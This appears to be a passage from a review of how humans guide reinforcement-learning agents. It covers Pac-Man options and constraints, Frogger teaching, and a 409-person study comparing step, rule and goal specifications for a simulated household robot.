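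In *Discovery, Evaluation, and Exploration of Human Supplied Options and Constraints*, Rosalia, Tokadlı and colleagues (2015) turned the strategies of stronger and weaker Pac-Man players into guidance, either as options or as constraints that ruled out certain moves. On the full-sized board, an agent with the stronger players' guidance did better than one with the weaker players' guidance. Both did better than an agent that had only single moves. The stronger players' guidance was about as good as guidance written by machine-learning researchers.

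This study did vary the level, but the agents with options also had constraints, so the options may not explain the whole improvement. The players described how they played, and the researchers turned their descriptions into a program. A good player might do less well when teaching an agent directly.

Even the stronger players supplied a harmful rule, to clear all the food from one quarter of the board before leaving it. The players sometimes broke this rule themselves. An agent that always followed it did much worse than one that could break it while still avoiding ghosts. The agent scored slightly higher when the rule was phased out than when it was dropped completely. In the phased version, the agent could ignore the rule 20% of the time at first and always by the end of training. The rule may have been useful for a beginner but too rigid for an agent that had learned the game.

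Burn and colleagues called a teacher "good" if the agent had an above-average score at the end of the human lesson. After further practice alone, the agents of "bad" teachers did better, with an average reward of 42.22 compared with 39.27. Burn and colleagues suggest that the "bad" teachers had led their agents to explore more of the game. The labels describe the immediate result of a lesson rather than the teacher's skill at Frogger, so this finding doesn't contradict the Pac-Man result. But it shows that an agent's score straight after a lesson can be a poor measure of the teaching.

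### Writing the steps or stating the goal

*Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ayalew, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the levels most directly. The table lists it alongside the other experiments.

| Task | Level of guidance | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|
| Baking a cake | Single actions | Rewards alone, then rewards with a way to steer |
| Mountain Car | Single movements | Form: judgements or instructions |
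| Radiation rescue | Single movements | Form, and how long an instruction lasts |
| Mario | Movements tied to objects | Good advice, bad advice or none |
| Frogger | Single movements | A human teacher, an automatic one or none |
| Cocktail and sorting | Skills | Form: suggestions or ratings |
| Pac-Man | Options and constraints, or single moves | Level, and the players' ability |
| Household robot | Sequences of skills, rules or goals | Level, and the way people express it |

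Ayalew and colleagues had 409 people program a simulated household robot online. Each person used one of four methods for three tasks, such as delivering coffee or moving a toy to the playroom. One group wrote a sequence of steps, and another wrote if-then rules. A third group stated only the goals, and a program worked out the robot's behaviour. The fourth group stated the goals and also listed the actions and features of the home that the program should consider. If a task had random starting conditions, a solution counted as correct only if it worked in all five test runs.

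| What people wrote | Correct | Average length | Average time | Usability, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 72% | 6.2 blocks | 4.8 minutes | 68 |
| If-then rules | 68% | 10.2 blocks | 4.3 minutes | 69 |
| Goals only | 60% | 2.8 blocks | 5.3 minutes | 62 |
| Goals, actions and features | 51% | 8.7 blocks | 5.3 minutes | 54 |

People who stated only goals wrote much shorter programs but did not finish significantly faster. They were less likely to get the program right than people who wrote steps, and their results did not differ significantly from those of people who wrote rules. The length of an instruction is therefore a poor measure of the effort it takes, since people still have to work out what to write.

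Many of the mistakes came from mixing levels. About a third of the people whose goal-only programs failed had listed every step as a separate goal instead of describing the final result. Another 20% had stated a goal that conflicted with what the robot could perceive. The robot sensed only the room it was in and remembered nothing, so it had to be able to observe the goal, such as an empty kitchen, at the end. Among people who wrote steps for tasks that needed a loop, 37% of those with incorrect programs had not used one.

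Goals worked better when the robot might face many different situations, for example when a toy could be in any of several rooms. On these tasks, people who stated goals did significantly better than those who wrote rules, and the advantage of writing steps disappeared. Someone who states the goal can leave the search to the robot instead of writing steps that cover each room.

The robot's world was small and fully known to the program, which usually worked out a policy from the goals in a fraction of a second, so participants could watch the result and correct their mistakes straight away. With a robot that had to learn through hours of practice, they might discover a badly worded goal only much later. Participants were also new to all four methods, and Ayalew and colleagues suggest that the shorter programs might become more useful with experience. The steps people wrote were already skills,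 such as "pick up the toy", so the experiment compares plans with goals and does not test guidance of individual movements.
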